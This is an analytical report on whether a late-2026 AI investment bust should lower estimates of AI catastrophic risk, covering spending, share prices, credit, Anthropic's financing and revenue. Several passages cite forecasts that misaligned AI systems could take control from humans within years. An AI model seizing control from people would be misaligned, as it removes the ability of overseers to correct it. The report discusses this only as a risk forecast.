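# Whether an AI investment bust should lower estimates of AI catastrophic risk

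## What is an AI investment bust, and which risk estimate could it change?

An AI investment bust is a large, lasting fall in the market value of AI companies, in lending to AI projects, or in spending on AI. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that the race for AI computing power had pushed companies to spend $2 trillion in two years. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, which run the largest networks of data centers. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

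Jacob Croxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, quotes the remark and takes such warnings as a sign of desperation in a failing business. Suppose Howell is right about the business, and share prices collapse and companies stop building data centers. Should someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at, say, 10 percent now lower that estimate? The answer depends on exactly what has collapsed and what the 10 percent measures.

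### Four events with one name

People use "bust", "crash" and "burst bubble" for at least four different events: a fall in share prices, a credit squeeze, a fall in capital spending and a fall in AI revenue.

A share price reflects what investors will pay today for a company's future profits. It can fall because they expect smaller profits, because interest rates have risen and distant profits are worth less, or because buyers had paid too much. No money leaves a company when its shares fall, since shareholders mostly trade with one another. But it becomes harder for the company to raise cash by selling new shares, and more expensive to pay its staff in shares.

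A credit squeeze, in which lenders charge more or refuse to lend, hurts some companies far more than others. A hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or software can buy many chips out of its earnings. A neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, lacks such profits. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects trouble to start with credit. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese digest whose title means "Who will burst the AI bubble?", summarizes an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Sharma sees four excesses in the boom: shares cost too much, investors hold too many of them, companies build too much, and companies borrow too much. He thinks rising long-term bond rates could end the boom. He also thinks the technology is real and that a few surviving firms would carry it forward.

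Capital spending is the money companies put into long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. A fall in capital spending is the part of a bust that most directly affects how much computing power AI developers will have later, because companies order fewer chips. The effect is easy to overstate, since chips already in data centers keep running and a company that halves its purchases is still adding new ones.

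AI revenue is what customers pay for AI products. It can fall because customers find the products disappointing, or because competition drives prices down even as use rises. It can also fall because investment dries up. Sharma points to circular financing, in which a technology giant invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the giant's services. If the investment stops, the giant loses that revenue, regardless of what ordinary customers think of the product.

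These events can trigger each other, in more than one order. Weak revenue may lower share prices, falling share prices may make lenders more cautious, and more expensive loans may force companies to cut their orders. But any one of these steps may not lead to the next. In October 2026, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13 percent the day after it published its third-quarter results, yet the company still planned to spend more. The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet's record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) described the fall as the worst in the stock's history, and Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, put the loss in market value at nearly $500 billion. The results showed record capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Gerut reported that Alphabet expected to spend $200 billion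 in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and that its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

So the shares fell while both capital spending and cloud revenue rose. The selling was not widespread. Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained that day. High spending was part of what investors disliked. The shares had also dropped in July, after Alphabet raised its spending plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

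A one-day fall in one company's share price is not a bust, but if the price had stayed low for years, Alphabet would have begun to find it harder to pay for its chips. It spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the quarter, and in June it had announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling equity. To keep raising money this way, it needs investors who are willing to buy its shares. Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quotes, called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

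### Why spending matters to the pace of AI

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test or run AI models. Developers use some of it to serve customers and some, called research compute, for experiments and training. Other companies own much of the compute that developers use. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that other companies may build it and rent it to them. Investors' money therefore passes through several companies before it becomes a working chip, and a shortage of money at any of them could delay the chip.

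The other main source of progress is better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements that give the same capability for less compute. The two multiply:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

AI progress can continue even if spending stops, because better methods let a developer do more with the chips it already has. Suppose that in one year a developer triples its stock of chips while better methods halve the compute needed for any given result. It can then do six times as much as before. If it had bought no chips and the methods had improved just the same, it could still do twice as much.

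A fall in spending could slow AI progress in two ways. It could limit the chips available for large training runs, and it could limit the experiments that researchers partly rely on to find better methods, since experiments also use compute. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) gives a small example. Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI (and no relation of Dylan Patel), worked with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, to find out why pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had become more efficient. They compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better designs, and the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. A developer can keep making such improvements in method without a new data center,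 but even this modest study used perhaps as much as $100,000 of chip time.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. The level has to be specified, because "as good as the best AI researchers" and "able to do every job" may be many years apart. In late 2026 informed people disagreed widely. Early that year, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI that outdoes human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. By November, his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) forecast AI that would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Another was that METR, an independent evaluation organization, found after three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing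 on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its own use of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), also from November, Erdil gave a chance of about 20 percent (10 to 20 percent at one point in the conversation) that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thought full automation was equally likely to come before or after 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of the explosion above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

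Erdil traced most of this disagreement to how far AI systems can improve themselves with a fixed amount of compute. If they can make many years of progress with the chips already installed, as Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not, a halt in new construction might come too late to matter much. But if they soon run short of chips for experiments, the same halt could delay progress by years. People with different timelines will therefore disagree in advance about the effect of a bust.

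### Risk by a date and risk at any time

Catastrophic risk here means the probability that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The definition excludes other harms, however serious, such as lost jobs, bad medical advice, ruined pension funds or a financial crisis caused by the bust.

An estimate of this probability is incomplete without a date. In Croxon's remark, the date was the end of the decade. In the November debate, Kokotajlo forecast that humans will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals within a couple of years unless something substantially slows the AI companies down. Other people estimate the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, this century or later.

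A bust could change the estimated risk of catastrophe by a given date without changing the estimated risk of catastrophe at any time. Suppose someone expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2033 and gives it a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. If a collapse in spending delays the arrival to 2038, the risk by 2035 drops almost to zero. The risk at any time is still 10 percent, unless the extra five years make the arrival safer or more dangerous. Two people who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about whether the bust lowered the risk, if one means the risk by 2035 and the other means the risk at any time.

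### Three routes from a bust to an estimate

A bust could delay dangerous AI systems, because with less money from investors, developers would get fewer chips and research would slow. This would happen only if capital spending fell and stayed down; a drop in share prices alone would not be enough. The slowdown would also take time to appear, because chips and buildings that companies had already paid for would keep arriving after new orders stopped. A delay would first affect estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by a given date.

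A bust could also be evidence about the technology, even if it cancelled no orders. Investors with money at stake may have noticed that AI products do less than people hoped, and an outsider could reasonably learn from their selling. How much the outsider could learn depends on what caused the bust. If customers stopped paying because the models could not do the work, that would be evidence about when AI will be able to do it. A rise in bond yields, as in Sharma's scenario, would tell us very little about that. Investors can also cut funding while still believing in the technology. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, reported that Wall Street still believed AI would transform the economy even as investors were "pulling back funding". Evidence about the technology can also change the risk estimate that has no date, because someone who concludes that present methods lead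 nowhere must ask what sort of AI will come instead and whether people could control it.

Finally, a bust could change what people do about the risk. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give to safety research. Politicians might lose interest in a technology that seems to have failed, or find it easier to regulate an industry that no longer props up the stock market. *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* argues that each failed prediction by a safety researcher may be used by those who want to dismiss the whole field. (An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. There have been two, usually dated to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.) These reactions could raise the risk while the slowdown lowers it, so knowing how long a bust would delay AI is not enough to tell whether the estimate should go up or down.

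### The answers on offer

Some people would lower their estimates a great deal. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* uses "bubble" to mean that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, do not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is addressed to effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. It asks those who expect AGI soon to revise their views when the bubble pops. It warns that they might instead reinterpret the evidence to show they were right all along, or push the date back a year at a time, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars.

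Others would lower them a little. A comment under *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies and leave a glut of cheap compute, which might make the slowdown "a wash" for AI developers.

Another group would barely change its risk estimate. *Bubble Politics* describes careless investment alongside a good deal of sensible investment, and expects frontier AI to remain very active after the careless investors leave. *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* argues that the possibility of a winter alone is no reason to stop preparing for AGI by 2030. One could also raise the estimate, on the grounds that a crash would harm safety work more than AI development.

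Some people already see no catastrophic risk from AI, so a bust could not lower their estimate. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) that rogue technology is not going to kill anyone and that we should worry about the financial bubble instead.

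## How near is a bust in late 2026?

Of the four events that people call a bust, a large fall in AI share prices was plainly under way by the first week of December 2026. A credit squeeze had hit part of the industry, and the weaker borrowers faced very high interest rates. Capital spending had not started to fall. The hyperscalers had barely changed their spending plans, and forecasters expected them to spend much more in 2027. Anthropic's revenue had grown several times over during the year, while OpenAI's had stopped growing in the autumn.

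### Spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, the planned total was about $640 billion. The four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans imply at least another $200 billion by the end of December. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times that of 2024.

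They also told investors to expect more in 2027, and have already signed contracts for much of it. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce had recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent.

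Only Microsoft lowered its spending plans in October. It cut them by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-center capacity it meant to use, not because it wanted to save money. Sterling (2026) reports in *Bubble or Boom?* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. Amazon expected to hold about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before final installation, which it called routine. In October, these companies were short of buildings and electricity.

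However, all these plans date from before the worst share falls of November, and the four companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from their business after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If spending grows again in 2027, much of the increase will have to come from lenders and shareholders. Hyperscalers could mostly ignore a bad month in the bond market a year or two ago, but they are less able to do so now.

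### Share prices

Technology stocks fell early in China. By late October the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, stood about 40 percent below its midyear peak. Sterling cites a Reuters count of roughly $480 billion in losses.

Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 47.5 percent between a record high on October 6 and November 20, losing more than $2.5 trillion in value. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 17.9 percent over the same period. Several of the causes listed in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey 2026) have little to do with whether AI is useful. Nvidia faced a scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a reported investigation of its accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Politicians of both parties wanted tighter control of chip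 exports. Investors also doubted that companies could keep up their AI spending, though Nvidia had just reported runaway demand and raised its revenue forecast.

Politics also contributed to the fall in AI stocks. In the midterm elections of early November, voters backed limits on data centers and the Democrats won. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent on November 5, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) connected the selling to fears that the new Congress would slow construction. Pauses in construction would threaten spending even if every investor were enthusiastic about AI. Analysts at UBS estimated that such pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the American data-center capacity expected in 2028.

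Two weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50, closed just over $97, and fell to $88.91 the next day. News outlets disagree about the company's total value. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion at the first close, while CBS News put it above $2 trillion at the day's peak. The change in share price is too small to explain that gap.

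The selling resumed on December 4. Nvidia lost another 7.81 percent after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Choe's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026) reports that the day's losses erased Wall Street's gains for the week. Most shares outside technology performed better.

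This fall is certainly large, but nobody can know after two months whether it will last. It had not stopped AI developers from selling shares, since Anthropic found buyers for $81 billion of stock on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows.

### Credit

Lenders turned on CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, in October. In June it had sold bonds that yielded 9.675 percent. By the middle of October investors could buy the same bonds at a price that gave them about 15 percent, a Reuters finding that EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) relays. (A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the buyer pays less for the same interest.)

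The higher yield shows what new lenders would ask, but it does not change what CoreWeave pays on those bonds. Borrowing another $10 billion at 15 percent instead of 9.675 percent would cost the company over $500 million more a year. Interest already took $640 million of its $2.575 billion revenue in the second quarter, or about 25 percent. It owed $35.6 billion in all, though it could still draw on $10 billion of agreed credit at the end of June.

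The prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to pay, also suggested a high risk of default. By October 15, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost nearly 11 percent of the sum insured per year. If a default would cost lenders 60 cents on the dollar, a common assumption, an insurer charging that price breaks even when the chance of default is about 18 percent a year, or a little over 60 percent across five years. Insurers want extra pay for carrying such a risk, so their actual estimate was probably lower. In November, after the elections, the price rose to a record.

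It is hard to say what set off the October selling. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) points to a bad inflation figure that briefly pushed the ten-year US Treasury yield above 5.30 percent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company. The *Financial Times* found a wider problem, according to 赵's summary in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”* ("Not just CoreWeave: data-center bonds are being sold off en masse"). The newspaper listed the immediate causes as OpenAI's decision to postpone its flotation until 2027, slower quarterly growth at Anthropic, and an OpenAI revenue figure well below what investors had expected.

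The *Financial Times* looked at bonds that each finance a single data center and are secured by the building and its rent. Bonds for Hyperion, a project that Meta partly owns and will rent, fell from above 100 cents on the dollar in early July to about 92. Bonds for a Georgia site that Microsoft will rent fell below 88. These tenants are among the richest companies in the world, so lenders must have feared delays rather than unpaid rent. About $18 billion of loans tied to an Oracle data center in New Mexico also traded at distressed prices after local opposition held up permission for its power supply.

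Borrowing terms had begun to tighten before October. 赵's September reporting described a CoreWeave data-center bond that paid 9.25 percent, 2.7 percentage points more than similar bonds. But *The Economist*, cited by EconoTimes, estimated that companies across the AI supply chain had still borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026 by mid-October. Tom Murphy of the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle thought that opposition to new data centers made working ones more valuable.

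### Who pays if Anthropic cannot?

A developer with little profit can build on a huge scale if a richer company backs its commitments. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August by the research group Epoch AI, describes how this worked for Anthropic. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's sales times twelve) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI found that other companies had raised $49.7 billion of debt to carry out the plan.

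Most of it, $34.5 billion, buys TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic. It borrows from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo, buys the chips in racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks. They also have a promise from Broadcom, which sells parts of the TPU systems and so benefits when Anthropic installs more of them.

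The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different claims:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while all $34.5 billion was outstanding. Broadcom could take over the lease, in which case the lenders might lose nothing, or it could have the racks sold. If the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would pay them the $18 billion they were still owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would get $2 billion back. Broadcom's liability is capped at a reported $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks were nearly worthless or Broadcom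 itself could not pay. The sums would be smaller for most of the lease, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive and Anthropic then pays down the debt.

The other $15.2 billion pays for building data centers at five sites. At each one, a developer borrows to put up the building, the company Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. But its promise there takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings, and they charge 7.75 percent interest.

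Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. Its best evidence is the B tranche, in which investors risked $4.5 billion on Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the chips, in return for 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 paid. Lenders also arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so they were not simply following a boom in sales.

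### Did that conclusion survive October?

Anthropic's flotation in November raised more money than all the debt that Epoch AI had traced, and shares are a safer way to raise it because shareholders cannot demand repayment. The bond sell-off did reach Anthropic's build-out. Bonds for River Bend, Hut 8's Louisiana campus and one of the five Anthropic sites, fell to about 94 cents on the dollar in October. That fall hurts bondholders, but the developer already has the cash. A drop to 92 cents raises the yield on a ten-year bond by a little over one percentage point. New projects would cost more on such terms, but many would still go ahead.

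The conclusion looks doubtful for neoclouds without a rich guarantor. Epoch AI did not claim that it holds for them, since its argument relies on Google and Broadcom. A business that must refinance at 15 percent, and already spends a quarter of its revenue on interest, cannot expand for long by borrowing. If several neoclouds stopped buying chips, the effect on AI developers would depend on whether hyperscalers bought those chips instead. They probably would have in October, when they wanted more capacity than they could get.

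The larger doubt is about the next round of financing. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028. The first deal covered a little over one gigawatt, so repeating the arrangement at that price would require roughly $600 billion to $700 billion of debt, and somebody would have to guarantee most of it. The guarantees would also be weakest when lenders most needed them, because Anthropic would probably default only in a slump in demand for AI, when second-hand racks would sell badly and Broadcom's own business would be shrinking. Broadcom's shares were among those that fell sharply on December 4.

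Money and construction limits affect each other, although the August study might suggest they are separate. The New Mexico loans went bad because a power supply was late. A local permit dispute can therefore become a credit problem within weeks, and more expensive credit can then stop a project that already has its permit.

### Revenue

Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's prospectus, which also shows a loss of $104 billion from January to September, much of it from a single exceptional charge. According to Epoch AI, annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Bond investors noticed that growth had slowed by October, but nobody reported that it had stopped.

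OpenAI's revenue growth did stop, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February and reached about $50 billion by the end of September. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below the company's target for the quarter. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this on December 3, and *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) summarizes the report in Korean. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped. The *Journal*'s sources blamed a poor reception for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) makes the same connection.

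OpenAI's two months of flat revenue could mean that customers don't want more AI, or that they prefer a competitor's. Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI and leads in tools for programmers, which suggests that customers prefer a competitor's. The reason makes little difference to OpenAI's creditors, because the company has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, or fifteen years' worth of revenue at the present rate. It held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, so it has time, but it has also had to accept a smaller funding round than it wanted, at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a fall in revenue does lead to a fall in capital spending, OpenAI's contracts are a likely place for it to start, because Oracle and others are building data centers that they expect OpenAI to pay for.

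### The gap that Gartner forecasts

According to 赵, the research firm Gartner estimated in October that operators of AI data centers need to take in a combined $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a reasonable return. Gartner expects customers to pay them no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion. It warns that if investment continues on its present path, companies may have to write down more than $4 trillion of assets by 2032. It also expects 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently before 2030.

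The best reply is that a total of this kind depends heavily on the growth rate. If customers pay data-center operators $116 billion in the first of five years and the amount doubles every year, the total is $3.6 trillion. If it grows 2.6-fold every year instead, the total is $8.5 trillion. (The starting figure is hypothetical, chosen to produce these totals, and Gartner's own path may differ.) Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in five months, so growth of 2.6-fold a year is not absurd for a young market. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company could fund its plan and that its cloud business could grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

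That reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic started from a small base, and 40 percent a year is far short of 2.6-fold, although that figure describes a cloud business that sells much else besides AI. Some of the revenue also depends on circular financing, which would stop in a bust, so that revenue can't be relied on to prevent one. Gartner is probably right that some owners of data centers will lose a lot of money. But its forecast assumes that spending continues as planned, and companies that see the shortfall coming can slow their spending before 2030. Hyperscalers can also tolerate poor returns for years. The forecast therefore gives good reason to expect failures among the weaker borrowers, but much less reason to expect total spending to collapse in any particular year.

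### A crash forecaster's record

People have predicted this bust for some time, and few have put dated odds on it. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on a forum for effective altruists, did so in the comments under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024). Ellen defined the event with some care: within five years of August 2024, investment in AI falls by a large amount, AI shares crash, and both stay down for at least three months. The published odds went like this:

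| Date | Chance of a crash by August 2029 |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80% or more |
| October 2024 | 90% or more |
| November 2024 | 80% |
| February 12, 2025 | 40% |
| February 27, 2025 | 50% |
| March 8, 2025 | 60% |
| March 17, 2025 | 70% |

Ellen cut the odds sharply, to 40 percent, in February 2025 after seeing how quickly technology executives had gained influence with the new Trump administration. The odds went back up as Microsoft cancelled some data-center deals, the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a cheap competitor to American models, and OpenAI failed to produce a convincing successor to GPT-4. Ellen thought the cut had been an overreaction.

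A forecast for a five-year window should not normally halve in three months and then regain most of the loss in five weeks. The swings suggest that Ellen was following the news more than any stable model of when investors lose patience, though Ellen deserves credit for giving numbers that anyone can check. By December 2026 the event had not happened. Shares had fallen for only two months, and investment had kept rising through September. The deadline is still almost three years away.

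Ellen never treated a crash as a reason to worry less about AI. The first forecast came with a warning that, within 20 years, companies could automate major sectors of physical work and put society on a path to total extinction. The February 2025 comment also raised a problem with lowering risk estimates when a crash arrives. If investment rises enough first, a "large reduction" may still leave it higher than it was when the forecast began. The four hyperscalers spent about $250 billion in 2024, the year Ellen first predicted a bust. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and then cut that in half, people would call it a bust, but they would still be spending twice as much as in 2024.

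## What does a crash in prices say about the technology?

Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in the autumn of 2026, and in the same weeks the company raised its revenue forecast. Learning about AI from such a fall requires knowing why investors changed their minds, because only some of their reasons concern the technology.

### What a share price measures

To value a share, investors estimate the company's profit for each coming year, reduce each amount to allow for the wait and the risk, and add up the results:

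share price = sum, over every future year t, of expected profit per share in year t ÷ (1 + interest rate + risk premium)^t

The discount rate is the interest rate investors could earn on safe government bonds plus a risk premium, the extra return they want for owning something that might fail. The risk premium rises when investors become less willing to take risks.

A higher discount rate lowers share prices even if profit forecasts stay the same, and it lowers them most when the profits are far away. Suppose the discount rate rises from 6 to 8 percent. A dollar of profit expected next year loses less than 2 percent of its present value, but a dollar expected in twenty years loses 31 percent. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), a statistical study of technology shares, notes that the values of the largest technology companies increasingly reflect what investors expect AI to earn in the long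 run, as well as current earnings. The same rise in the discount rate should therefore lower these companies' share prices more than a supermarket chain's.

Share prices can also fall because investors become less uncertain about growth, even if their average forecast stays the same. Suppose a company will pay its owners $1 a share next year, investors want a 10 percent return, and they are sure the payment will grow by 5 percent a year forever. A standard formula, payment ÷ (required return − growth), values the share at $20. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent, the share is worth $12.50 in one case and $50 in the other, or about $31 on average. If they then learn that growth will be 5 percent, the share falls by more than a third. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) applies this idea to AI and predicts that share prices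 will fall relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

### Can good news about AI lower AI share prices?

In theory, shares can crash because a technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which a small new sector uses an invention of unknown value. The sector's results provide evidence of that value, and the rest of the economy adopts the invention only if the expected gain in productivity outweighs the cost of switching and the remaining uncertainty.

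While the new sector is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return for the risk. As adoption becomes likelier, everyone's wealth starts to depend on the invention. Investors can no longer escape the risk by owning other shares, so they require a higher return and will pay less for the new sector's shares. Good news about the invention therefore raises both expected profits and the discount rate, which is the return investors require. Prices climb at first because the profits matter more, but close to adoption the discount rate matters more, and prices fall as the invention is about to spread through the economy.

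If AI worked like this, a crash might even be a reason to shorten timelines. It probably doesn't. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, ran the original computer code again and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption. They approximate the share price like this:

log(price) ≈ log(price if the economy adopted the invention today) + w × (value that adoption risk would destroy)

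Here w is the fraction of the model's remaining time that people expect to pass before adoption. Good news raises the first term and shrinks w, and prices crash only if w shrinks very suddenly. That happens when the economy gets a single chance to adopt, on a date fixed in advance, because just before that date a little good news can change the expected adoption from "never" to "now". When people can adopt at any time, w shrinks gradually and the price rises throughout. Pástor and Veronesi also tried a version that allowed adoption at any time, and thought it behaved much the same. But for that version they reported only the ratio of share price to book value (the accounting value of a company's assets), and this ratio can fall because book value grows faster than the price.

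Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern the theory predicts, falling prices alongside rising profits. They found that prices and profitability fell together in the dot-com crash, and rose together from October 2022 to December 2025 for companies held by five AI investment funds. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, wider adoption is unlikely to be the reason. Nvidia's share price fell in late 2026 while its revenue was still growing, which looks more like the predicted pattern than anything in their data, but a reported accounting investigation and an election are simpler explanations.

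### Five causes of a crash

The commoner reasons for a crash leave different traces:

| Cause | What one would observe | How far to move timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Bond yields rise, and shares with distant profits fall in other industries too | Not at all |
| Blocked power or permits | Chips wait for buildings, and the rent for chips already running rises | Not at all as evidence about methods, though new compute arrives later |
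| Price competition | The price of a given AI task falls and use grows, but profit margins shrink | Not at all, or slightly shorter |
| Slow adoption | Models improve on tests, but customers don't renew or expand their contracts | Slightly longer for automated AI research, perhaps years longer for automation of most jobs |
| A stall in capability | Much larger training runs bring little improvement at several developers | Longer by years |

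**Interest rates.** A fund manager may sell AI shares because a bad inflation figure makes higher interest rates more likely, without having learned anything about AI. Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) reported that AI shares had been swinging for months on worries that expensive loans would slow data-center construction. Analysts can test this explanation by comparing AI shares with shares in other companies whose profits are equally far off, such as young biotechnology companies. If AI shares fall much further than those, interest rates cannot fully explain the drop.

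Reuters reported that on the worst day of the sell-off that followed the November elections, shares in three data-center operators each fell by more than 14 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet fell by about 2 percent. Investors would sell in this pattern if they feared that new data centers couldn't get power and permits, but also if they feared for any company with weak finances, so the pattern doesn't distinguish well between the two. The rent for working chips is a better guide. Rents rise if new data centers can't open, because customers bid against each other for the existing ones, and fall if customers have lost interest in AI.

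Price competition can make AI companies earn less even as their products become more useful. If the price of a task falls by 80 percent and customers buy three times as many tasks, revenue drops by 40 percent. Willison (2024) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who compared OpenAI to Netscape, maker of a leading web browser in the 1990s. Gruber thought the AI revolution was real, but that no developer had a technical advantage that would keep competitors out. If so, investors in OpenAI could lose their money even if AI transforms the world. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, which fits Gruber's view that a lead does not last, though it doesn't show that the whole industry will end up without profits.

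The programmer Max Woolf, whom Willison also quotes, similarly argues that models can solve important problems and still cost too much to give investors a decent return. If prices fell because developers found cheaper methods, that is algorithmic progress, and timelines should, if anything, get shorter. If developers are selling below cost to win customers, the fall in prices is not evidence about their methods.

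If prices crash because customers are slow to adopt AI, the implications for the technology depend on why they hold back. A bank may hold back because its lawyers haven't approved a model or because its old software can't connect to it. Such delays are common with new technologies and can last a long time. But the bank may also have tried the model and found that it made too many mistakes, in which case the weak sales are evidence about capability. Even then, they are better evidence about when AI will do most other jobs than about when it will automate AI research, because AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for banks.

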